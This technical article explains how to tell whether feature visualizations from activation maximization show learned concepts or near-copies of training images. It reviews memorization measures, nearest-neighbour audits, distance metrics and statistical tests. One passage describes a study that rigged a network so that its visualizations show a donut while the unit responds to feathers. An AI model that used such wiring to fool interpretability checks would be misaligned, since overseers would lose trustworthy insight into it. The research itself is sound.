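# Learned concepts or copied training data: testing explanations produced by optimization

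## What optimized explanations are and how they could copy training data

Optimized explanations are images or texts that researchers generate by computer search to find out what some part of a neural network responds to. The search starts with random noise, or with an existing picture or sentence, and changes it in small steps until the chosen part responds strongly. A person then looks at the result and infers what that part detects. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues called the procedure activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and many later papers call it feature visualization. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies it to networks that classify tissue samples, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it to a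 network that reads images of patients' neurons.

An optimized image can mislead a viewer about what the network learned. Suppose the optimization produces a face. The image may illustrate something general that the network learned, such as what thousands of faces have in common. But it may also closely match a photograph of one particular person in the training data. Or the face may come from the optimization procedure and have little to do with the network under study. A viewer who sees only the finished image cannot tell which of these happened.

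### Networks, units and embeddings

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To train an image classifier, researchers collect photographs with labels such as "bell pepper" (the training data), run them through the formula, measure how far the answers are from the labels, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Many of the networks that researchers have tried to explain with optimization were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The weights stay fixed after training, and they can still carry information about particular photographs even though the network doesn't store the image files. To check that a network has learned more than its training examples, researchers test it on held-out examples, which come from the same source but weren't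 used in training.

The formula works in layers, and each layer consists of units. In the simplest case, a unit is a single neuron, which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. A high activation means the unit responds to the current input. A unit can also be a channel, which applies one small detector at every position in the image; an output, such as the score for "bell pepper"; or a direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons. A layer's activations form a list of numbers that can serve as an embedding, in which similar inputs have similar numbers. One layer of CaffeNet, a much-studied image classifier, turns every picture into 4,096 numbers.

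### Activation maximization

Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximization holds the weights of the explained network fixed and adjusts the picture. Erhan and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

where $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on it. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so that simply turning up the contrast cannot raise the activation without limit.

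They filled a small image with random pixel values between 0 and 1. Then they computed the gradient, which gives how much the activation would change for each pixel if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. They moved all the pixels a small step along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average size of the training examples, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising noticeably. The output of such a search is called a visualization.

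On larger networks the bare search mostly produces noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person can recognize nothing. Training shaped the unit's behaviour only on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and many other arrangements happen to produce a high activation. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, while natural images contain mostly slow changes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) traces part of the noise to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

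The usual remedy subtracts a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - R(x)\,]$$

$R(x)$ is large for images that look unlike photographs. A common choice adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes speckle costly and smooth areas cheap. Each step of the search then becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

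with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ setting how much the activation and the penalty count. Blurring the image a little between steps has a similar effect. So does shifting or rotating it at random, since only patterns that survive small movements then build up.

Any constraint of this kind is a prior, and it affects the result. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* uses two penalties, one on the strength of the wave patterns that make up the image and one on bright pixels. The second is meant to produce dark backgrounds, so a dark background in such an image is weak evidence about the unit.

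Hand-made penalties mainly repair fine texture. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes bell pepper images with several shiny green fragments scattered around and no whole pepper. A generator is a stronger prior. It is a separately trained network that turns a code $h$, a list of numbers, into a realistic image $G(h)$, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \,[\,a(G(h)) - R(h)\,]$$

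Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced this variant in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* and obtained images that look almost like photographs.

A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the role of the prior explicit. Let $p(x)$ describe how probable each image is among natural images. Suppose one wants a collection of images with a given average activation that otherwise departs from $p$ as little as possible. The answer is

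$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ rises with the activation one asks for and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The single most probable image under $q$ maximizes $a(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. That is the penalized search again, with $R(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. If $\beta$ is very large, the activation dominates and the result can drift into noise. If $\beta$ is small, the result is whatever the prior makes likely, even if the unit barely responds to it. The formula also has a consequence for copying. A generator that has stored some of its training photographs has sharp peaks of probability at those photographs, and $q$ can inherit the peaks.

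People often choose the settings by eye. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a model that predicts brain responses, found that the run with the highest activation did not give the clearest face, and it recommends selecting images by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) also kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. Selecting by eye is reasonable if the aim is a readable picture, but it may favour copies as well as concepts, because a copied photograph is also very readable.

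### Why build an input instead of picking one

It would be simpler to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the nine that activate the unit most, but a real photograph contains many things that could be activating it. Nguyen and colleagues consider a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. If lawn mowers are always photographed on grass, we can't tell from the photographs whether the unit responds to the machine, the grass or both. In a search that starts from noise, grass should appear only if it raises the activation. The synthesized lawn mower did come with grass, which made them more confident that the unit had learned the context too.

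That argument weakens as the prior gets stronger. A generator trained on the same sort of photographs has also learned that lawn mowers stand on grass, so it may add a lawn whether or not the unit responds to one. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from search without a prior to picking real photographs, and warns that strong priors give more realistic results but risk bringing back misleading correlations.

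Synthesis is also practical because the training data may be unavailable, and the picture that would activate the unit most may not exist in any collection. Real photographs still have the clear advantage of variety. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a plain search suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Further searches, with an added term that rewards differences between the results, produced some images without eyes. The real photographs with high activations included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Neither the first visualization nor a single photograph would have made it clear that the unit responded mostly to fur texture.

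### Concepts, likenesses and copies

*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the literature defines memorization in inconsistent and sometimes contradictory ways. Some papers use the word for any fitting of the training data, so we need narrower terms to discuss copying here.

A *concept* is a property that many training examples share and that the unit would still respond to if any single example were removed from training. Fur texture is plausibly a concept. A *near-copy* is an output that matches one training example far more closely than it matches comparable unseen examples. This comparison matters because some subjects vary little. For example, any picture of a plain red ball resembles some photograph of a red ball.

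An output has *class likeness* when it shows what the members of a class have in common without matching any one of them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) aimed for something like this by maximizing a class's score, with a penalty on large pixel values, to produce an image "representative of the class".

*Counterfactual memorization* is the change in a model's behaviour on an example when that example is left out of training. It measures dependence, and no comparison between pictures enters into it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as

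$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$. The left-hand average is over subsets that contain $x$, and the right-hand average is over subsets that do not. Averages are necessary because training runs also differ by chance, and that variation easily hides the effect of one example.

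An imaginary data set shows how a near-copy can occur without high counterfactual memorization, and the reverse. A classifier trains on 1,000 pictures labeled "lighthouse". Ten are frames of the same lighthouse, shot within a few seconds, and one is a salt shaker in the shape of a lighthouse. The search for an image that activates the lighthouse output returns something almost identical to the fourth frame. If that frame is removed and the classifier is retrained many times, the search still returns nearly the same image, because the network learns the same thing from the other nine frames. The share of models that classify the fourth frame correctly falls only from 99 to 98 percent, so its counterfactual memorization is 0.01. Models that trained on the salt shaker label it correctly 95 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, so its counterfactual memorization is 0.85, yet no visualization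 looks anything like a salt shaker.

Experiments on language models show the same split. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 versions of a small language model on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For 100 of the questions, they included the original answer and four variants, each with one token (a word or piece of a word) replaced. Leaving out one of these records raised the model's prediction error on it by 0.495 on average, against 1.410 for a record without duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers much more closely, with an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap between texts, from 0 to 1) of 0.363, against 0.070 for the unique answers. They reproduced some duplicated answers nearly word for word and others hardly at all.

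Zhang and colleagues found that among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorization tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

A model may reproduce a text even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted the sequences that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. Many had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping passages left in the data, while others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the sequence. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the share to about 1 percent. None of these experiments involved activation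 maximization, but the main cause also applies to images, since a model can learn the content of a deleted photograph from near-duplicates.

### What the unit responds to and what the output shows

Whether a visualization is correct depends on the unit as well as on the picture. Setting the two against each other gives four cases.

| | Output shows a concept | Output shows a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
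| Unit responds to a shared property | Correct: the image illustrates the property | Misleading: one example passes for the whole property |
| Unit responds to one stored example | Misleading: the image hides the storage | Correct: the image shows the stored example |

A near-copy therefore does not by itself show that the method has failed, because if a unit stores one photograph, that photograph is the right explanation of that unit.

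Small artificial networks show that such storage can happen. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible properties into two neurons and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on few examples represented each example with its own direction, while those trained on many represented five of the shared properties and largely ignored the rest. In a follow-up experiment by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeating an item five times in a data set of 30,000 was enough for it to displace one of the five properties. One network can therefore have directions for both individual examples and shared properties, at least at this toy scale.

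For real image networks there is a measure of how far a unit singles out one training picture. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, call it UnitMem:

$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u) = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's activation on the training picture that activates it most, averaged over slightly altered versions of that picture, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other training pictures. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every picture and 1 if it responds to only one. Many units in self-supervised networks, which train without labels, scored high. In the deeper layers of a network trained with labels, most units were more selective for a class than for an individual picture. On that evidence, near-copies of training pictures are more likely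 to be correct explanations in self-supervised networks than in the last layers of a classifier.

A high UnitMem score does not prove that a unit has memorized a picture. A unit that detects a rare property will also score high if only one picture in the sample has that property, and the score does not involve retraining the model without that picture. Wang and colleagues did find that the score rose when they deliberately trained a single unit on one picture. They also found that average scores fell under differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence, although some units still scored high.

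Hidden storage, where the image shows a clean concept but the unit holds one example, is harder to notice because nothing in the picture looks suspicious. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from the artificial images of the search, and passes on a feather unit's signal for photographs and a donut unit's signal for artificial images. When they manipulated the visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They rigged this network and did not try to hide a stored photograph, but the same wiring would also hide one. They also found that in ordinary networks, visualizations activate largely different units than natural images do.

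Some outputs, such as the unreadable bell pepper, fall outside the table because they show neither a concept nor a copy. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of an image generator that works by removing noise in many steps, gives another example. One direction inside the generator produced clear human figures at two of the steps examined. At a third step, the search returned plain images resembling its own prior, with an activation of 1.8, compared with 6.7 for the strongest result. Such images are not evidence for or against the unit storing a training example.

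### Where a copy can come from

A near-copy in a visualization can come from the explained network's training data, the generator's training data, or the image the search started from. Only a copy from the explained network's training data shows what the network's unit has stored.

A generator can reproduce a photograph that the explained network has never seen. Both networks are often trained on ImageNet, as in the 2016 experiments, so finding the original photograph there does not show which network it came from. Simpler priors can also bring in training images. *Feature Visualization* describes a method that pulls patches of the output towards their closest matches in a database of patches from training images.

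The starting image matters because a search may change it very little. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) starts from averages of groups of training images, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that results depend heavily on this choice. In an extreme case from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the search starts from a photograph of a school bus, and a slight change is enough for a network to label it "ostrich". The output still looks like the bus, so it is a near-copy of a real photograph, whether or not that photograph was in the training data.

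## Comparing an explanation with its closest training examples

The most direct check for copying is to retrieve the training images closest to an optimized image and compare them with it. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the most common way to detect copying in image generators. The check requires a distance, a number that is small when two images are alike. The result depends heavily on the choice of distance and on what counts as small.

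### A search through a generator, and its audit

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues ran this check on the images from their generator-based search. Two of the co-authors, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had trained the generator to run CaffeNet in reverse. It takes a code, which is the list of CaffeNet's activations at one layer, and rebuilds the photograph that caused them. During training, the rebuilt image had to resemble the original pixel by pixel and cause similar activations in CaffeNet. It also had to be classified as a photograph by another network that was learning to tell rebuilt images from photographs.

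The search starts from a random code, not a photograph, and follows the gradient back through the explained network and the generator. The penalty $R(h) = 0.005\,\|h\|$ discourages large codes. The researchers also ran held-out ImageNet photographs through CaffeNet to see how large each number in the code normally gets, and capped it at three standard deviations. This limit improved the images substantially.

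They tried codes from four layers. Codes from the convolutional layers, where each number describes a small region of the picture, gave repeated fragments. They chose the layer with 4,096 numbers because codes from the later layers, where each number depends on the whole picture, gave whole objects.

This design could produce a copy of a training photograph. The generator was trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their codes, so if the search ends near the code of a training photograph, the output should resemble that photograph. The resemblance should be only rough, because codes from later layers give poorer reconstructions than codes from early ones.

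Nguyen and colleagues compared a sample of synthetic images with their closest training photographs. For an image that activates the "lipstick" output, for example, they retrieved the lipstick photograph from the training set with the smallest pixel distance to it. They then repeated the search once for each of CaffeNet's eight layers, measuring distance between that layer's activations, which gave up to nine photographs to compare with each synthetic image. They reported no evidence that the method memorizes training images.

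They also called this a much harder test than searching the whole data set. It is harder in the sense that a lipstick looks more suspicious next to another lipstick than next to a red car. But the closest of about 1,300 lipstick photographs can never be closer than the closest of all 1.3 million. The generator had trained on every class, so the search would have missed a copied photograph with a different label.

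The audit also relied entirely on visual judgement. The paper gives no score for how close each pair is and no cut-off for calling something a copy. If a synthetic lipstick stands at the same angle as the one in the retrieved photograph, the network may have stored that photograph, or people may tend to photograph lipsticks at that angle. To tell which, a viewer would need to know how closely a new lipstick photograph usually matches its nearest neighbour in the training set. Nguyen and colleagues used held-out photographs to set the limits on the code but did not include them in the audit.

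When the generator and the explained network trained on different collections, searching both can also help locate the source of a copy. Nguyen and colleagues used the same ImageNet generator to visualize a network trained on MIT Places, a set of 2.5 million pictures of scenes. A near-copy of a picture found only in MIT Places would suggest that the explained network was the source, while a near-copy of one found only in ImageNet would suggest that the generator was. The audit did not allow this comparison because both networks had trained on ImageNet.

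### Pixels, embeddings and copy detectors

Pixel distance compares two images position by position. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use the form

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and each value lies between 0 and 1. Saving an image as a JPEG of medium quality moves it by about 0.02 on this scale. A picture of Barack Obama from the image generator Stable Diffusion was easy to recognize but lay more than 0.3 from every training image, so they did not count it as a copy.

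An image can be close to a training image in pixel distance without being a copy of it. Nasr and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and looked for outputs within a distance of 0.05 of a training image. Nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. Pixel distance can also miss a copy, because moving a detailed picture sideways by a few pixels can change almost every value in it. Activation maximization often shifts or rotates the image at random between steps, so a stored photograph could come out slightly displaced and might not be detected.

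Embeddings are less sensitive to such shifts. A common choice is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Researchers usually compare two CLIP embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Captions describe content, so two different photographs of a dog on a lawn can score very high. CLIP is therefore more useful for recognizing that two images show the same class than for finding copies. Nasr and colleagues tested CLIP and SSIM, which compares local structure, on CIFAR-10, and neither reliably identified the copied images.

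The late layers of CaffeNet have the same weakness. The last one consists of 1,000 class scores, so two photographs with similar scores are close together there even if they share no detail. Optimization also pushes one of an image's scores as high as it can, so an optimized image may lie far from every real photograph in that layer even if it is a copy of one. The eight layers in the 2016 audit are therefore not equally good tests for copying.

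Copy-detection embeddings are meant for this task. They should give an altered copy nearly the same numbers as its original, and keep two different pictures of the same subject apart. SSCD is a widely used one. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) summarize the literature as finding that plain pixel distance detects copies poorly and that SSCD does better, especially on complex, high-resolution images.

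On CIFAR-10, however, they found that no single distance was enough to find the copies. They generated 50,000 images with each of two generators and ranked them by closeness to the training set, once with SSCD and once with a pixel distance that takes the neighbouring images into account. The two rankings produced "very different results", and both missed many copies. For one generator, the top 300 images from each ranking hardly overlapped, which left just under 600 different images. They labelled these by hand as exact copies, partial copies (in which only some aspects of a training image recur) or neither. For the other generator, they took the top 250 images from each ranking, and only the SSCD list contained partial copies.

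### Measuring closeness against the neighbours

The pixel distance in that comparison comes from Nasr and colleagues, who designed it to deal with the blue skies. They noticed that a picture of a blue sky lies close to many training images at once, while a copy lies close to one and far from the rest. So they divide the distance to the candidate by a multiple of the average distance to the nearest training images:

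$$\ell(\hat{x},x) = \frac{d(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S} d(\hat{x},y)}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the output, $x$ is the training image it may copy, and $S$ contains the $n$ training images closest to $\hat{x}$. They set the multiplier $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $n$ to 50, and found that the results did not depend much on either choice.

Suppose the candidate is at distance 4 and the neighbours are at an average distance of 10. The calibrated distance is 4 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.8. If the candidate is at distance 8 instead, it is 1.6. Because the multiplier is 0.5, a value of 1 means that the candidate is half as far away as the average neighbour. The nearest training image has a calibrated distance of at most 2, which it reaches only if all 50 neighbours are equally far away.

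The correction can reverse which of two images ranks as closer to its nearest training image. Nasr and colleagues show an output with a blue sky at a pixel distance of only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but about as close to many others. If all 50 neighbours were at 0.06, its calibrated distance would be 2. They also show a true copy at a pixel distance of 0.07, with almost all other training images more than 0.2 away. If its neighbours averaged 0.2, its calibrated distance would be 0.7. A cut-off between 0.06 and 0.07 on pixel distance alone would classify the sky image as a copy and miss the true copy.

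Calibration does not help detect displaced or altered copies, because it uses the same pixel distances. The same division would work with embedding distances only if the embedding already places the copy closer than its neighbours.

### Held-out examples as a yardstick

A low score still needs to be compared with the scores of images that cannot be copies, such as held-out photographs. These photographs show how close an image can get to the training set just by belonging to the same classes.

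Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* for a generator trained on ImageNet. For each generated image, they used CLIP to find the most similar of the 1.28 million training images. The average similarity was 0.850, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs, so the generated images were on average less similar to the training set than new photographs were. Without the held-out figure, a reader could easily take 0.850 as a sign of copying.

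Deng and colleagues conclude that their generator is "firmly in the non-memorizing regime", but an average similarity is weak support for this because a few copies barely change it. If one generated image in a hundred were a perfect copy with a similarity of 1, and the others averaged 0.8485, the overall average would still be 0.850, only 0.0015 higher than without the copies. The use of CLIP to measure similarity adds to the doubt, because CLIP separated copies from other images poorly on CIFAR-10.

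Image quality also affects the comparison. Bai and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 pictures generated by BigGAN by their distance to the training set, and the closer pictures generally looked better. Within the closest fifth, they could see no further difference in quality, so a smaller distance there mainly meant a closer match to a training picture. A generator with visible flaws may therefore pass a comparison of averages because the flaws make its images less similar to all photographs. In the study by Deng and colleagues, a competing generator's average similarity rose from 0.845 to 0.870 when a setting pushed its images harder towards their class. The rise could reflect more typical images, more copying or both.

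Visualizations are even more likely to benefit from this effect, since many look much less natural than a modern generator's output. A visualization that is farther from the training set than held-out photographs are could still be a distorted copy. The opposite result is more informative, because poor quality cannot explain it. Bai and colleagues found, for example, that BigGAN's pictures were closer to the CIFAR-10 training set than pictures from a separate test set were.

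Checking images one at a time avoids the problem with averages. *TraceDiffusion* (Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues, 2026) generates faces by starting from a training photograph and steering away from the person in it. A separate detector compares each result with the whole training set and keeps the highest similarity score. The researchers set the cut-off for a match so that 5 percent of real photographs of people outside the training set exceeded it. The detector reported false matches for 5.4 percent of a further set of unseen people. It matched 5.6 percent of the generated faces to someone in the training set other than the person they started from.

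They also tested the detector by making the model reconstruct the person in the starting photograph. The detector matched 96.9 percent of these reconstructions to that person, compared with 1.3 percent of the results with steering. The 2016 audit had no such control, so it is hard to know whether a viewer would have noticed a copy. However, the detector recognizes people, so it cannot tell a stored photograph from a new picture of the same face.

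A false-alarm rate of about 5 percent also limits what the comparison can rule out. If 1 in 500 generated faces were a copy of another person in the training set, the share of matches would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, the same as the gap between 5.4 and 5.6 percent. A stricter cut-off would help, but setting one accurately requires many more held-out photographs. Significance tests are needed to judge whether a given gap could be due to chance.

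Held-out lipstick photographs would be the right baseline for a visualization of the lipstick output. Held-out images from all classes would be misleading, because some classes vary much less than others. If a unit responds only to a small patch of the image, the comparison should use patches from both training and held-out images.

### Fragments, mirror images, blends and flags

An output can copy part of a training image and place it in a new scene. If the two images match exactly in one of 16 equal tiles and differ by 0.3 in each of the others, the pixel distance for the whole image is 0.29, close to the 0.3 it would be if no tile matched. Ross and colleagues discuss real cases in which image generators repeat a layout or an object but change its colours or textures. In their Stable Diffusion example, the outputs are far from the original in pixel distance, but a viewer can easily see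 the shared layout.

Comparing images tile by tile can reveal a copied fragment, but the result depends on how the tile distances are combined. Nasr and colleagues cut pictures into 16 tiles and used the largest tile distance, because otherwise pictures with the same grey background looked falsely similar. This works for finding copies of whole images but not fragments, since a single new tile is enough to hide a copied one. The smallest tile distance would expose the fragment, but it would also match every patch of clear sky with every other. To find fragments reliably, one would have to calibrate each tile against its own neighbours and allow for the fragment having moved.

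Pixel distance can also miss a mirrored copy. Take a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1. Its mirror image is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. A plain grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 0.5 away. A search by pixel distance would therefore rank the grey row ahead of the mirrored copy.

An explanation could plausibly be a mirrored copy of a training image, because many training procedures flip pictures at random to add variety. Nasr and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generators this way. A network may then have seen the mirrored version of a photograph as often as the original, even though only the original is in the collection. The search should therefore include a flipped version of every training image. It also has to account for cropping. Stable Diffusion was trained on random square sections of wider pictures, so a thorough comparison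 has to try every possible alignment. Embeddings might reduce this work, but only if they respond in the same way to a picture and its mirror image, which one can check by flipping some known photographs.

Blends are harder to detect because they have no single source image. Suppose any two images in a collection are 0.4 apart, and an output is the exact average of two of them. The output lies 0.2 from each of its two sources and about 0.35 from every other image. With 50 neighbours and a multiplier of 0.5, its calibrated distance is about 1.17, well above the 0.8 in the earlier example, although every pixel comes from two photographs. One could instead search for the pair of training images whose mixture best reproduces the output, then do the same for held-out images and compare the errors. As more images are added to the mixture, the result approaches an average of the class, and at some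 point "class likeness" describes it better than "copying".

The comparison fails for a class such as a national flag or a company logo, where every example looks like the concept itself. A network that learned the flag from thousands of pictures and a network that stored one of them could produce the same image. Held-out pictures of the flag would also be extremely close to the training set, so an output that was equally close would not stand out. If the output includes an incidental detail, such as a particular crease in the cloth or part of a photographer's watermark, it probably comes from one picture or from duplicates of it. A flag without such details gives no evidence either way.

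Ross and colleagues describe this situation for generators in terms of local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which an image can change and still belong to the set. A logo can vary in far fewer ways than a photograph of a street. If the images a model produces around some point can vary in fewer ways than the real data can, the model has overfitted, or fitted its training examples too closely. If the real data can hardly vary there either, even a perfect model will reproduce the training image. Ross and colleagues call this second case data-driven memorization and note that comparing a model's fit on training and test data cannot detect it.

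In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the training images that the generators copied exactly had considerably lower estimated dimension than the others, which suggests that many exact copies were of this data-driven kind. But a low value doesn't reliably indicate copying, because simple pictures often got low values even when they were not copies. *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (Hasegawa and Yasuda, 2025) used a different measure, based on the share of random starting points that lead a generator to a given training picture. The pictures that were easiest to reproduce by this measure also tended to have simple compositions. An exact match is therefore weaker evidence of storage when the picture is simple than when it is complicated.

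### How duplicates hide a copy

Rules that compare the nearest training image with its neighbours assume that each training image occurs once. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, use a rule that needs only the two nearest training images, at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. They flag an output as a possible copy when

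$$1.82\,d_1 < d_2$$

With $d_1 = 4$ and $d_2 = 10$, the left side is 7.28 and the rule flags the output. If the training set also contained a slightly different version of the copied photograph at distance 4.2, $d_2$ would drop to 4.2 and the rule would no longer flag the same output. In the imaginary data set from the previous section, the ten frames of one lighthouse would likewise keep the rule from flagging a copy of the fourth frame.

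The calibrated distance averages over 50 neighbours, so it tolerates a few duplicates but fails when there are many. If 1 of the 50 neighbours is at distance 4 and 49 are at distance 10, the score is 0.81. If 30 are at distance 4 and 20 at distance 10, the average neighbour distance falls to 6.4 and the score rises to 1.25. This is a serious weakness, since the rule is least reliable for duplicated images, which Nasr and colleagues report are far more likely to be memorized than others.

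Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the collection before searching it. The rule then flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of their generated images, a result they describe as "not a general guarantee of non-memorization". They measured distances between compressed versions of the images, and note that these distances do not necessarily reflect how similar the images are in content.

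Removing duplicates creates a new problem for flags and logos. If the procedure treats all pictures of one flag as near-duplicates, it leaves only one. A correct image of the flag is then close to that picture and far from everything else, so the rule marks it as a copy, even if the network learned the flag from thousands of separate photographs. Counting the close matches in the original collection, before duplicates are removed, reveals such cases. Nasr and colleagues include this count in their definition of memorization, which requires that no more than a chosen number of training images lie within a small distance of the example. The count doesn't show whether the matches are copies of one photograph or separate photographs of the same flag, so someone still has to look at them or find out where they came from.

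## Statistical tests for how close is too close

A similarity score needs a baseline, as the comparisons with held-out photographs showed, and statistical tests make that baseline precise. The scores that occur without copying form the null distribution, and the p-value is the share of that distribution at or beyond the observed score. If one in a thousand uncopied lipstick images scores at least as high as a visualization of the lipstick output, the p-value is 0.001. But it is easy to choose a null distribution that describes the wrong situation, which makes the p-value misleading.

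### Comparing distances to the training set

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a test that uses three sets of images: training images, held-out images and a generator's outputs. For each output and each held-out image, one computes the distance to the nearest training image. Then one pairs every output with every held-out image and counts the pairs in which the output is farther from the training set. If the generator has learned the true distribution of the data, that should happen in about half of the pairs. With $m$ outputs, $n$ held-out images and a count of $U$, the score is

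$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

Meehan and colleagues compare this score with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They take a score far below zero as a sign of copying and one far above zero as a sign that the generator fits the data poorly. For example, 500 outputs and 200 held-out images make 100,000 pairs. If the output is farther in 40,000 of them, $Z_U$ is −10,000 / 2,417, or about −4.1. A standard normal variable falls that low about twice in 100,000 draws.

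A generator may copy some kinds of image and draw others badly, and the two effects can cancel out in a single overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore sort the images into cells of similar images, compute the score in each cell and average the results. They tested this on BigGAN's images of three ImageNet classes: coffee, soap bubble and schooner. The average stayed below zero until they raised the variety of BigGAN's outputs almost to its maximum. With only 50 held-out images per class, they could use no more than three cells.

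### Missed copies and false alarms

Cells don't always prevent the cancelling. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a toy generator for points scattered along two half-moons. Forty percent of the time it returned slightly shifted copies of 20 training points, and otherwise it returned points scattered too widely. Without cells, the 2020 test found no copying. With 20 cells, it detected copying when the copying rate was 30 or 40 percent, but not when it was 10 or 20 percent.

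Their alternative examines the surroundings of each training point. Let $B$ be a ball around a training point, $p(B)$ the share of real data that falls inside it, and $q(B)$ the share of outputs. An output inside the ball counts as a copy if

$$q(B) \ge \lambda\, p(B) \quad\text{and}\quad p(B) \le \gamma$$

With $\lambda = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.00025$, the ball must be tiny and the generator's samples must land in it at least 20 times as often as real data do. This detector found the copying at all four rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it would still miss a generator that puts a colour filter over its training images, because the filtered images are far from the originals in pixel distance.

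False alarms are a bigger problem for visualizations. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, applied the 2020 test to artificial data in five clusters. A generator that returned only the exact cluster centres scored −16.14, although it had copied no training points. One that returned only training points scored −25.26. They also tested generators trained on CIFAR-10, then replaced the training images in the calculation with test images the generators had never seen. The scores hardly changed, so something other than copying must have caused them.

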